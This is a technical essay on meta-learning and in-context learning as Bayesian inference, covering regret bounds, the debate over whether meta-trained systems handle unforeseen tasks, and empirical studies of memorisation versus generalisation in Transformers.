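For systems that adapt through memory, one can work out exactly what the training loss rewards. Let task τ come up in training with probability P(τ), and let P(s|τ) be the probability that it produces the sequence s. The network's own probability for the sequence is π(s), the product of its predictions for each step. Meta-training lowers the average of −log π(s) over tasks and sequences:

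Σ_τ P(τ) Σ_s P(s|τ) · (−log π(s)) = −Σ_s ξ(s) log π(s)

where ξ(s) = Σ_τ P(τ) P(s|τ)

The loss depends on the sequence but not on which task produced it, so we can average over the tasks first. This gives ξ(s), the overall probability that the sequence comes up in training. By a standard result of information theory, the right-hand side is lowest when π equals ξ. The ideal network therefore predicts with a weighted average of all its training tasks, called a Bayesian mixture, which is the Bayes-optimal predictor for this task distribution.

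Such an average adapts to the data. At each step, its prediction is

ξ(next | past) = Σ_τ P(τ | past) · P(next | τ, past)

Bayes' rule updates the weights P(τ | past) after each flip. It multiplies each task's weight by the probability of the observed face under that task, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Tasks that predict well gain weight and soon dominate the average. If the biases are evenly spread, the resulting predictions follow Laplace's rule. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss must match these predictions.

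When several rules fit the data equally well, the starting weights determine which one a learner prefers. Ortega and colleagues ask what comes after 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people would answer 5, but the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also produces 1, 2, 3, 4, followed by 29. A learner can prefer 5 only because it gave the simpler rule more weight to begin with. In meta-training, that weight is how often each rule came up.

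The mixture also comes with a guarantee. Since ξ(s) is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, it is at least as large as any one of them, P(τ)P(s|τ). Taking logarithms to base 2, which measures losses in bits, gives

loss of the mixture − loss of a predictor that knows τ ≤ log₂(1/P(τ))

A predictor loses one bit when it gives a probability of one half to what happens. The bound applies to the total excess loss over a sequence of any length. For a task with a prior probability of 1/1024, the excess is at most 10 bits, or an average of 0.01 bits per flip over 1,000 flips. Each halving of the prior adds one bit to the bound. If the prior is zero, the right-hand side is infinite, so there is no bound.

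Realizability is the assumption that the true task has a non-zero prior. (Genewein and colleagues use the word for a separate condition, that the network can represent the mixture.) A uniform prior over coin biases violates this assumption because it gives each exact bias zero probability, but Laplace's rule still predicts well because biases close to the true one make almost the same predictions. Over 100 flips, its total log loss is at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, more than that of a predictor that knows the coin's bias. Predictions suffer when nothing in the mixture behaves much like the true task.

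### Bayesian behaviour in trained networks

A real network may fail to reach the ideal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 task distributions for which they could compute the best possible behaviour. Ten were prediction problems with random data, such as coin flips and three-way choices, and four were problems with two slot machines. They trained recurrent networks on 20-step episodes, with ten training runs per problem, and compared them with the exact solutions over 500 episodes.

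The trained networks' predictions nearly matched those of the exact solutions, and on the slot machines the networks earned nearly the same rewards. Networks trained from different random starting weights behaved differently early in training but almost identically by the end. In the examples that the researchers extended to 30 steps, the networks continued to match the exact solutions closely beyond the length used in training.

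Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the network and the exact solution store in memory. For coins, the exact solution needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues had already found that the memory states of a small network, trained on sequences of ten flips, formed a grid that looked much like the grid of possible counts. Mikulik and colleagues fitted a translation from one system's memory to the other's and checked whether the translated memory still produced the right output. Translating from the network to the exact solution worked very well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the network stores more than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states. On the slot machines, the memories of even untrained networks translated fairly well, so a match between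 memories is weak evidence there.

A network with too little memory could not match the exact solution. Performance dropped sharply in networks that saw only a short window of recent steps, and on some problems a longer window did not fully restore it.

These results are good evidence that meta-training can find the Bayesian mixture on small problems, though some networks in other experiments missed it. The results provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because the test tasks came from the same distributions as the training tasks.

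Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse how quickly a simplified Transformer approaches the ideal. With squared error as the loss, they split the expected error in two:

expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap measures how far the trained model is from the Bayes-optimal predictor. Training on more and longer sequences reduces it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the current task that even the ideal predictor has, and it falls only as the system sees more examples of that task. When the task is to estimate a coin's bias, and biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the posterior variance averages 1/(6(n + 2)) after n flips, which is 0.083 before the first flip and 0.024 after five. If training mixes several types of task, uncertainty about the type falls exponentially with the number of examples.

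Wakayama and Suzuki also allow for a shift in the inputs. The shift adds a penalty to the Bayes gap in proportion to the Wasserstein distance, which measures both how much probability has to move and how far. This covers covariate shift, but the relation between input and output must still come from the training mixture. Their Transformer averages over the examples in its context, so their order has no effect, which is reasonable only if the order carries no information.

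### A sequence outside the mixture

An alternating sequence shows what the guarantee still provides when the true task has a prior of zero. In this example, we meta-train a predictor on coins that show 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7, both equally common. We assume training succeeds completely, so the predictor is the exact Bayesian mixture, and then show it 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

| Seen so far | Weight on the 0.3 coin | Predicted chance of a 1 | What comes next | Cost in bits |
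|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 1 | 1.25 |

After each 0, the evidence favours the 0.3 coin, so the predicted chance of a 1 falls to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, just before a 1 arrives. The 1 then cancels the evidence, and the prediction returns to one half. The predictor's log loss therefore alternates between 1 bit and about 1.25 bits, for a total of about 1,126 bits over 1,000 flips. Always guessing one half would give a loss of 1,000 bits, and a predictor that knew the pattern would have no loss.

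This does not violate the bound on excess loss. Each coin has a prior of one half, so the mixture's total loss can never exceed either coin's by more than 1 bit. After 1,000 flips, the mixture has exactly the same total loss as a predictor committed to either coin. But the guarantee is only relative to the tasks in the learner's own mixture, and both coins predict this sequence worse than guessing does.

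Better training would not help, because the predictor is already optimal for the coins it trained on. Genewein and colleagues expect networks to get closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but in this case the ideal predictor itself makes the mistakes. An actual network might do better or worse than the table. The two coins produce 100 alternating flips with a probability of about 10⁻³⁴, so how the network handles such a sequence has practically no effect on its training loss. Ortega and colleagues note that a network's response to situations absent from training depends on how well it happens to generalise.

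Now suppose that 1% of training sequences alternate, starting with 0, and the rest come from the two coins. The total excess on an alternating sequence is at most log₂ 100 (about 6.6 bits), however long the sequence lasts. Each pair of flips multiplies the weight of both coins by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 before rescaling, while the alternating pattern keeps its full weight. The pattern's probability therefore rises from 1% to 52% after six flips and 96% after ten, and later predictions add almost nothing to the excess.

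This safeguard lowers the combined prior of the two coins from 1 to 0.99, which adds at most log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits, to the total log loss on any ordinary sequence. A designer can use the same method to prepare for a source that switches from one coin to another.

A designer who spreads the prior over more patterns has less probability to give each one, because the probabilities must add up to 1. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 flips. If they all get the same weight, the bound is 100 bits, the same as the loss from guessing. A prior is useful only if it favours some patterns over others, and the results then depend on whether those patterns occur.

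The network also will not add a pattern that the designer left out. In the two-coin world, preparing for alternation would not improve predictions for either coin, so the loss does not reward it. Ortega and colleagues concede that a fixed task distribution can be "restrictive and unrealistic", and suggest letting it change over time.

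## The argument that nothing rewards preparing for the unforeseen

In 2019, Ortega and colleagues called a fixed task distribution restrictive in a list of challenges for future work. In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues made this limitation the centre of an objection to meta-learning as a whole. They argued that meta-learning moves the closed-world assumption from the data to the tasks, so an agent can become perfect at meta-learning without ever learning how to learn in the ordinary sense.

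### From a fixed distribution to stored solutions

Their target is the usual design in reinforcement learning, of which RL² is an example. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers draw the training tasks from a fixed distribution and train for a long time, so the agent practises every kind of skill that the tasks need.
2. The test tasks come from the same distribution, so the agent has nothing left to discover except which task it is facing.
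3. An optimal agent therefore finds out which task it is facing and then runs the solution it already has.
4. Doing this takes no ability to acquire a new kind of skill.
5. An agent can therefore be optimal without that ability, and it may struggle when the world produces a task unlike those it practised.

Lehman and colleagues call their sketch a caricature and grant that real agents mix identifying with acting, but the sketch fits some results well. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the agent that learned to pull the informative eleventh slot machine first had already learned everything about these problems except which machine was good.

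They call this approach anticipate-and-train. Designers collect problems, add any others they can imagine, train a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) until it stops improving, and release it into a world that keeps changing. Randomising the training environments doesn't change this approach, and neither does asking testers to attack a model and then patching the weaknesses they find, because someone still has to think of the variations.

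Lehman and colleagues instead favour diversify-and-filter, in which many different solutions exist side by side, each in effect a bet on what the future will be like. Unforeseen events eliminate some of them, the survivors produce new variants, and the process never finishes. In their view, science, competition between firms and biological evolution work largely in this way. The main difference is timing, since anticipate-and-train requires the designer to list the surprises before training starts, whereas diversify-and-filter tests existing solutions against surprises as they happen.

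Filtering relies on an assumption too, namely that whatever has survived many past surprises is more likely to survive the next one. That is reasonable but far from certain. Trilobites, an example from the same paper, lasted for over 200 million years and then died out. Filtering also causes real losses, because it works by letting bad bets fail. A hospital could not choose its sepsis alarm by running fifty versions and keeping those with the most survivors, because patients could die under the others.

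### Does an optimal agent only recognise tasks?

It isn't always clear what counts as a stored solution. A network trained on coins of every bias can't store a separate solution for each coin, since there are infinitely many, so it counts heads and tails. This behaviour can be described as learning each new coin, which it is by Thrun and Pratt's definition, or as applying a single skill, estimating a bias, every time.

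The argument depends heavily on what counts as a new kind of skill, and nobody has a good definition. Lehman and colleagues say a practical account of what makes one situation qualitatively different from another still has to be worked out. Ortega and colleagues had the same problem with training tasks. A designer who wants a system to have some capability needs to know what property the training tasks must have, but the researchers knew of no adequate formal language for describing the structure of tasks.

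The argument also assumes that the agent has enough memory for everything it practises. Suppose each training sequence repeats a block of ten flips. There are 1,024 possible blocks, and the designer uses 512 of them, all equally often. One learner memorises the 512 blocks and uses the early flips to work out which one it has been given. Another memorises no blocks, guesses the first ten flips, and then predicts that each flip will match the one ten flips earlier.

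| Learner | Total loss on a practised block | Total loss on a block left out of training | What it has to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the blocks | 9 bits | Infinite | 512 blocks, or 5,120 bits |
| Copies from ten flips ago | 10 bits | 10 bits | The last 10 flips |

The memorising learner is the exact Bayesian mixture for these tasks, so no other learner has a lower average loss on them. On a block left out of training, one of the first ten flips lands on a face to which it gave zero probability, because none of the blocks it memorised matches the sequence up to and including that flip. The copying learner handles every block of ten, but its average loss in training is one bit higher.

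In this example, the objective slightly favours the learner that can't cope with anything new. Lehman and colleagues suspect that this also happens on a larger scale, and that optimising an agent hard for the situations its designer expects can make it more fragile in others. They compare this to the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders relied on models built on the assumption that large numbers of risky loans would not default together.

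Limited memory can reverse the preference. A network too small to hold 5,120 bits would do better by copying, and would then handle the other 512 blocks as a by-product. Ortega and colleagues note that no finite model can remember a potentially infinite set of skills, so large task distributions may push real networks towards general procedures. These procedures can fail too, as the copying learner would if the blocks grew to eleven flips.

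### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Readers could take the argument to support any of these claims about the ability to handle unforeseen change:

1. The training objective does not require it.
2. Training does not produce it.
3. No meta-learning objective could reward it.

For a fixed task distribution, the claim that the objective does not require preparing for the unforeseen is close to a theorem. Sequences that the training tasks never produce do not affect the average loss, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss whether its behaviour on them is excellent or terrible.

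The standard set-up also gives an agent no practice in coping with one surprise after another. Meta-training clears the agent's memory before each new task, so it loses whatever it found out during the last one. Lehman and colleagues contrast this with an agent that meets new kinds of challenge in sequence over its lifetime and gets better at recognising and handling them.

The objective can even penalise sensible caution. In the paper's example, an agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. It then finds an unknown variety whose cap measures about the same as those of edible ones. If the training mushrooms represent all there are, the agent should eat it, because refusing wastes a meal. But if new varieties can appear, refusing is wiser.

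Training might still produce the ability to handle unforeseen changes, even if nothing rewards it. When many behaviours achieve the same loss, the network's design and the details of training determine which one the network learns, and the result can include abilities that nobody intended. Ortega and colleagues describe how meta-learning could arise by accident when a predictor reads an endless stream of data from one source. Because the predictor has a limited number of memory states, it must eventually return to some state again and again. The source may be in a different condition each time, so the stretches between returns act like separate tasks, and ordinary training on the stream becomes meta-training. They warn that designers can't easily control what such a system learns.

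Lehman and colleagues say only that an agent "may struggle" with an unknown unknown, and that there is no reason to expect it to generalise to kinds of task its designer failed to imagine. They concede that language models are useful in many open-ended situations, which they attribute to very broad training data and surprisingly good generalisation. That data also includes accounts of unforeseen events and of how people reasoned through them, though they consider it an open question how much this helps. As evidence of a remaining weakness, they cite the ARC puzzles, which test skills with little support in the training data. Models had only begun to solve these puzzles when they wrote, but newer models have largely mastered them. The argument about optimality cannot settle how well trained systems handle the unforeseen, so experiments on those systems have to.

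They allow that a meta-learning objective could reward the ability. They write that nothing in principle prevents machine learning from using diversify-and-filter, and that researchers could restate the meta-learning problem to include coping with unforeseen situations. They suggest, for example, ordering a language model's training text by date, letting several competing models develop in different directions, and keeping those that do best on later text. The models would then face events that their earlier training did not contain.

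The stronger claim still has some force. To reward an agent for handling a surprise, designers need an example of one, and once they have it, they have foreseen it. Lehman and colleagues quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." The same objection applies to Lehman and colleagues' own suggestion about dated text. If developers use text from 2020 to choose between models often enough, they will end up choosing models that suit 2020.

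However, different surprises can call for the same preparation. Lehman and colleagues mention an aircraft that carries more fuel than its route needs. Suppose the extra fuel costs $100 per flight, and running long without it costs $1 million. If no training flight ever runs long, the best policy is to carry none. If one flight in a thousand does, the fuel saves $1,000 per flight on average, so the best policy is to carry it. The designer may have been thinking only of storms, but the fuel also helps when a volcano closes the airport. An objective can therefore reward preparation for causes that nobody listed, but only if their effects resemble something in the training tasks.

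### A prior that covers everything

One can also defend the standard objective more directly. If the problem is that some changes have zero probability in training, the designer could give every change at least a small probability.

The most ambitious way to prepare for the unforeseen goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964, and Ortega and colleagues describe it as a possible task distribution. Repeated flips of a fair coin write a random program for a universal computer, which can run any program, and the program's output is the training sequence. A program l bits long has probability 2⁻ˡ, so simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, but every pattern that a computer can generate has some probability. This includes patterns that change, because a longer program can follow one rule for a million steps and another afterwards.

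Such a prior weakens the complaint that an optimal agent only recognises tasks. Formally, the agent still only identifies which program it is facing, but when the prior covers every possible program, this is hard to distinguish from learning in general.

The ideal predictor's excess loss depends on the prior it gives each program. By the bound on that loss, if a sequence takes a 300-bit program to generate, the ideal predictor can lose up to 300 bits more than a predictor that knows the program. That is negligible over a million flips, but if the system has only 100 flips in which to adapt, the bound is no use, because guessing loses only 100 bits. Some mistakes also can't be averaged away over a long sequence because they end it, as when a car crashes.

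Finite training makes the problem worse, because a network learns only from the programs drawn during training. A particular 60-bit program has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁸, so the chance of drawing it in a trillion training sequences is about one in a million. The exact mixture would gradually identify the program from its output, but a network that had never trained on it would have to generalise from other programs. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the optimum. No algorithm can compute the exact mixture, so it cannot be used in place of the network.

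Limited memory adds to the difficulty. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) presents an economic model of a person who must use a limited number of memory states to work out which of several states the world is in. The world is "big" if it has many possible states relative to the person's memory. Ignoring some of those states altogether can be the best strategy in a big world, but never in a small one. A finite network trained on Solomonoff's prior is in a very big world by this definition, and ignoring the rarest tasks presumably harms its performance least.

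Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) answer Lehman and colleagues in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* without needing a prior over all programs. A language model already gives some probability to every possible text, so in their view it can represent unknown unknowns as rare events or as part of the missing mass, the total probability of everything that has not appeared in a sample.

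Statisticians can estimate the missing mass without knowing what is in it. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of observations that occur exactly once. If a hospital records the diagnoses of 1,000 patients and 30 of those diagnoses appear only once, the estimated chance that the next patient has a diagnosis not yet on the list is 3%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) sets out a guarantee for this method:

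|missing mass − estimate| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

This holds with probability at least 1 − γ for N observations. At 95% confidence, the error is at most 16 percentage points with 1,000 patients and about half a percentage point with a million.

The guarantee for this estimate of unseen events requires all the observations, including the next one, to come independently from the same distribution. A hospital could have used its 2019 records to estimate how often new diagnoses would turn up if 2019's conditions continued, but that estimate would have been a poor guide to the spring of 2020. The 3% is also a total for all new diseases, so doctors can't use it to work out which ones are likely or how to treat them.

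Giving every text some probability also doesn't ensure that a model can learn every pattern. Laplace's rule gives every string of coin flips some probability, yet it can't learn alternation. Language models are trained on far more patterns than a coin predictor, so this reply probably covers many changes that a designer wouldn't have thought to list. That makes the fourth degree of change smaller but doesn't remove it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that choosing priors for matters beyond the model's knowledge "remains problematic".

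### Large worlds and retraining

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about whether meta-learning can deal with what Savage's followers call large worlds, where nobody can specify the prior or the probability of the data. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) propose meta-trained networks as models of human thinking. They claim that only meta-learning can construct optimal ways of learning for large worlds.

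Their running example is a biologist who measures three insects of a newly discovered species at 16, 12 and 15 cm and wants to predict the length of the next one. Suppose she knows that the average lengths of species are normally distributed around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' rule then gives a prediction of 13.8 cm, slightly below the 14.3 cm average of her three insects, because most species are smaller. In reality, she doesn't know these distributions, but if she had measurements of many species, she could meta-train a network on them to make nearly optimal predictions without anyone writing the distributions down.

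This is a real advantage. Binz and colleagues describe a Bayesian model of how people learn relationships between quantities. Its designers had to decide in advance how common each type of relationship is, and they chose 98.8% linear, 1.1% quadratic and 0.1% other non-linear. The model worked well, but no one could say why those were the right numbers.

Two commentators objected that the choice of training tasks is also a prior, and no easier to justify. They also understood "large world" differently, as a situation in which earlier assumptions no longer hold. Binz and colleagues concede in the original article that to change the assumptions about how the data arise, "we have to retrain the whole system from scratch". To allow for an environment that changes over time, a researcher can quickly edit a Bayesian model, but with meta-learning has to generate new data and train the network again.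 The commentators concluded that if every such change means retraining, meta-learning is justified only in small worlds.

That conclusion is too broad. The concession is about a researcher revising a model, and some changes need no retraining. Wang and colleagues trained agents on both fast-changing and slow-changing odds, and those agents could handle either. An agent that updates its weights in use can also start from what it has already learned. But the commentators seem to be right about a network with fixed weights that faces a change its training tasks left out. Binz and colleagues say much the same elsewhere in the article, where they don't expect a network trained only on insect lengths to find its way through a maze.

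Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) agreed in their response, *Meta-learning*, that meta-learned models have priors, but pointed out that researchers need only samples from those priors, "a much weaker requirement" than a formula for them. Researchers have already obtained such samples by asking people to generate them and by having a language model write realistic problems. Binz and colleagues added that Bayesian models that learn their own priors can do so only within a class of functions fixed in advance. They did not answer the objection about retraining.

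Their defence works for distributions that are hard to write down but easy to sample. A biologist, however, can't measure insects that will hatch in a climate that doesn't exist yet. Even when samples are plentiful, it is hard to know what training has achieved. Binz et al. acknowledge in *Meta-learned models of cognition*, the journal version of the article, that in complex settings nobody can verify that a meta-learned algorithm is optimal for the tasks it trained on.

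Binz and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic that such models will become much more general. They write that meta-learning already involves training on a collection of tasks, and "we only have to make this collection more diverse". Lehman and colleagues describe the same strategy as the dominant form of anticipate-and-train, in which researchers collect data that are as diverse as possible and hope that the network generalises.

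## Generalisation beyond the training tasks in small models

In the example of the repeating blocks, a learner that memorised its 512 blocks had a slightly lower training loss than one that copied the result from ten flips earlier. A real network may still learn to copy, because a general rule can be easier to learn than a long list of tasks. Researchers have studied whether networks memorise their training tasks or learn a general rule, using tasks so simple that they can calculate the best predictor both for the training tasks and for all tasks of the same kind.

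### Many training tasks or few

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained Transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight weights. An input x is a list of eight random numbers, and the output is

y = w·x + noise

where w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The network sees up to 16 inputs from one task and has to predict each output before seeing it. The researchers drew a fixed set of weight vectors from a normal distribution, trained only on those, and then tested the network on fresh vectors from the same distribution.

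The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks is a weighted average of the vectors in the set. The best predictor for fresh vectors is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the weights from the examples and shrinks them slightly towards zero. A case with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose that the training tasks have weights 1 and −1, the noise has variance 0.25, and a new task with weight 0.4 produces the examples (1, 0.4) and (2, 0.8). The memorising predictor finds a weight of 1 almost nine million times as likely as −1, so it settles on 1. Ridge regression gives

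(1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 0.38

With up to about 64 training vectors, the network behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more vectors, it did much better on new tasks than that predictor, and eventually about as well as ridge regression. Its loss on the training tasks was then above the minimum possible, so it generalised partly because training had not fully minimised that loss.

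In sets of up to 16,384 vectors, more practice on the same vectors pushed the network towards memorising them, as one would expect, but in sets of 32,768 or more it moved the network closer to ridge regression. This threshold rose only about in proportion to the number of weights, roughly doubling from 8 weights to 16 and again to 32, although the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

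Limited capacity also helped. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions less accurate.

The fresh vectors had zero probability under the fixed training set, so the Bayesian mixture offered no guarantee for them. However, they came from the same source as the training vectors, which makes them new tasks from the same distribution in Baxter's sense. The network had learned about the source from a sample of its tasks. A harder test would exclude part of the source from training and draw the test vectors from that part.

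### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Their tasks were again linear, with ten weights, but every weight vector had length one, so each task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one point, the pole. A 90° cap is a hemisphere, and a 180° cap is the whole sphere. They trained twelve networks on caps from 15° to 180°, then tested each on tasks from narrow bands between the pole and the opposite side, with 50 examples per task.

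Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, the error was low in every band, including the one farthest from the training tasks. The change came at a similar angle in most variants of the experiment:

| What the networks learned | Cap needed for low error everywhere |
|---|---|
| Linear regression without noise | About 120° |
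| Linear regression with noise | About 135° |
| Yes-or-no classification | About 135° |
| A small non-linear function, all parameters on one sphere | About 60° |
| A small non-linear function, each layer's parameters on a separate sphere | About 135° |

The number of layers did not change the threshold, but the number of training tasks affected how well the networks generalised. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 networks on sets of 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of different sizes. Some networks failed even on new tasks inside the cap, some succeeded only inside it, and some succeeded everywhere. Networks trained on a small cap failed outside it even when they had seen many tasks.

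The successful networks did better outside the cap than the Bayes-optimal predictor for their training tasks. That predictor gives zero probability to every vector outside the cap, so after many examples its best possible estimate is the nearest vector inside. For a cap of 120° and a task at 175°, the nearest vector is 55° away, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.85, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Goddard and colleagues point out that the networks' advantage is a direct result of their failure to fit this predictor.

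Learning the cap would also have reduced their training loss only slightly. Without noise, ordinary least squares recovers all ten weights exactly from ten examples, wherever the task lies on the sphere. Knowing the cap can therefore improve only the first ten of the 50 predictions. It helps a lot if the cap is small, and the specialised networks did beat least squares when they had few examples. But in ten dimensions a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, so knowing that the task lies inside it helps very little.

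The result is also less dramatic than the angle suggests, since that figure means the networks had trained on most of the sphere. But high coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%. The missing tasks were also closely related to the practised ones, because reversing the signs of all the weights in a missing task gives a task inside the cap, with every output reversed.

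The family of tasks stays fixed throughout the main experiment. Every task is a linear function of ten inputs, the inputs always come from the same distribution, and the weights are independent of the inputs. Only the weights change between training and testing, and a network that has learned to do linear regression can already handle any weights.

Transformers have handled other shifts less well. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz in which Transformers failed when the distribution of inputs changed, and work by Yadlowsky and colleagues in which they mostly failed when the relation between input and output took a new form. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the first failure came from too little variety in the training inputs. When they drew the inputs from a cap and the tasks from the whole sphere, they again found a threshold, at about 105°, but the results were noisier.

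In another experiment they cite, by Hill, Eyre and Creager, the test vectors were at right angles to all the training vectors, and the networks failed again. Such a network could predict every training output while ignoring the parts of the input on which the new tasks depended. Training on a cap avoids this problem because the cap's vectors span all ten dimensions. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) treats such failures as a counterexample to the claim that good in-context regression proves a network has learned a general procedure. Some networks in the cap experiment had a procedure that worked on the whole sphere, but good results inside the cap would not have identified them.

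### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a trade-off between loss and complexity to explain why networks learn the general rule even when memorising gives a lower training loss. They trained Transformers on regression, on classification, and on drawing balls from urns with fixed proportions of several colours, which extends coin flipping to more than two outcomes. For a limited set of training urns, the memorising predictor infers which urn the balls probably came from. The general predictor is Laplace's rule, extended to more than two outcomes.

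They describe a network's predictions as a weighted average of these two predictors. The weight on the memorising one is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔC

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. When η is negative, the general rule dominates. As training continues, the first term grows and the penalty stays the same, so the network eventually shifts towards memorising. The constants α and γ control how quickly the evidence accumulates, and β controls how strongly complexity counts.

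In the repeating-blocks example, the learner that memorises 512 blocks saves one bit on each training sequence but stores about 5,100 bits more than the learner that copies. If we simply add up the bits, with α = 0 and γ = 1, memorising becomes the better choice after about 5,100 sequences. With 768 blocks, the list grows to 7,680 bits and the saving shrinks to 0.42 bits per sequence, so it takes about 18,500 sequences, more than three times as many. If evidence accumulates more slowly, with α = 0.5, it takes about 26 million sequences even with 512 blocks.

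Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to the predictions of real networks and could then predict how the networks would behave under other training conditions. In regression, their formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. The time before memorising took over grew faster than the number of tasks, as in the block example. Wider networks memorised more and had a lower fitted penalty for complexity. The fit covers only sequences from the training tasks, and the experiments were all ones where two predictors are enough to describe the network well.

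This account conflicts with part of the earlier regression study, in which Raventós and colleagues argued that short training did not explain the behaviour of networks above the threshold. When they trained the smaller network for two million steps, it was still moving towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising in the urn task even when there were many urns. Both observations may be right, since the formula from Wurgaft and colleagues allows the shift to memorising to take arbitrarily long when the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

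Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, give a more detailed reason why the general rule comes first. They studied kernel regression, a simpler kind of learner whose internal features stay fixed during training, so that its progress can be worked out mathematically. The memorising predictor for linear regression is a complicated function, but one can write it as a sum of simple and increasingly complicated terms. The learner picks up the simple terms first, in three stages:

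1. It predicts with the average of all the training vectors.
2. It adds a term that multiplies each example's input by its output and sums the results. This is close to ridge regression and works for new vectors.
3. It adds terms that depend on finer details of the training set, which pull its estimate towards the nearest training vector.

In their account, the general rule is an unfinished version of the memorising one. It is also approximate. The second stage recovers on average 64% (16/25) of each weight in a new task with eight weights and 16 examples, and 96% with three weights and 96 examples.

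The third stage depends on how the training vectors are arranged as well as how many there are. Turnbull and Simon chose four vectors in three dimensions, with an average of zero and equal spread in every direction. A network with fixed random features generalised almost perfectly from these four tasks and had not memorised them after a billion samples.

In one experiment, ordinary Transformers were trained on three sets of 256 vectors that differed mainly in kurtosis, a statistic that reflects how often extreme values occur. Networks trained on randomly drawn vectors began to memorise first. When the set's excess kurtosis was reduced to 30% of its original value, memorising began later, and when it was removed, the network generalised throughout training. A large random sample may therefore help mostly because it resembles the full distribution more closely. A designer can get the same benefit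 from fewer tasks, but only by knowing the distribution the new tasks will come from.

### When in-context learning fades

Before these explanations appeared, Singh, Chan and colleagues found that a network can learn to use its context and then lose the ability (*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2023). They trained Transformers to label images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each sequence contained eight labelled images and a ninth to classify. The context always included images of the ninth character's class, so the network could copy the right label. But each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

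Researchers tested which method a network was using by randomly assigning the labels 0 and 1 to two classes, so that only the context could provide the answer. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept improving. The network lost the ability to copy from the context even though copying would still have solved every training sequence. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Deeper networks did not reliably keep the ability. It faded more slowly when there were more classes or when some classes were much more common than others, but extreme imbalance prevented it from appearing at all.

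In-context learning can give way to a mixture of memorisation and reliance on the context, rather than to memorisation alone. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a two-layer network. The network memorised each character's label but gave the right answer only if that label appeared somewhere in the context, though it could be beside the wrong image. This mixed strategy reused the second layer of the in-context one, and in-context learning emerged quickly only because the two shared that layer. In-context learning persisted when the image to be classified was an exact copy of one in the context.

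Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated when the change should happen in a simple model of text. Each document has one of D topics, and each topic has its own frequencies for K words. The general rule is again Laplace's, applied to word counts, and learning it takes an amount of data that does not depend on the number of topics. The specialised predictor has to learn about D × K frequencies, so it emerges only when the training words outnumber them. With N documents of T words each, the best possible learner's average excess loss over the fully specialised predictor is approximately

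DK / (2NT)

With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, there are 16,384 frequencies. After training on ten times that many words, the excess is only about 0.05 per word (using natural logarithms), and the learner has mostly specialised. One-layer Transformers followed the same pattern. Their loss on new topics fell at first, then rose as they learned the frequencies of the training topics. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general rule must eventually fade as data grows, unless something limits the network's size or training.

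More data was harmful here because it all came from the same 512 topics. Adding topics along with documents would delay the change, and with enough topics the network can keep the general rule for a very long time. A large training set is therefore not necessarily diverse, and adding more data from the same topics can make a network worse at new tasks.

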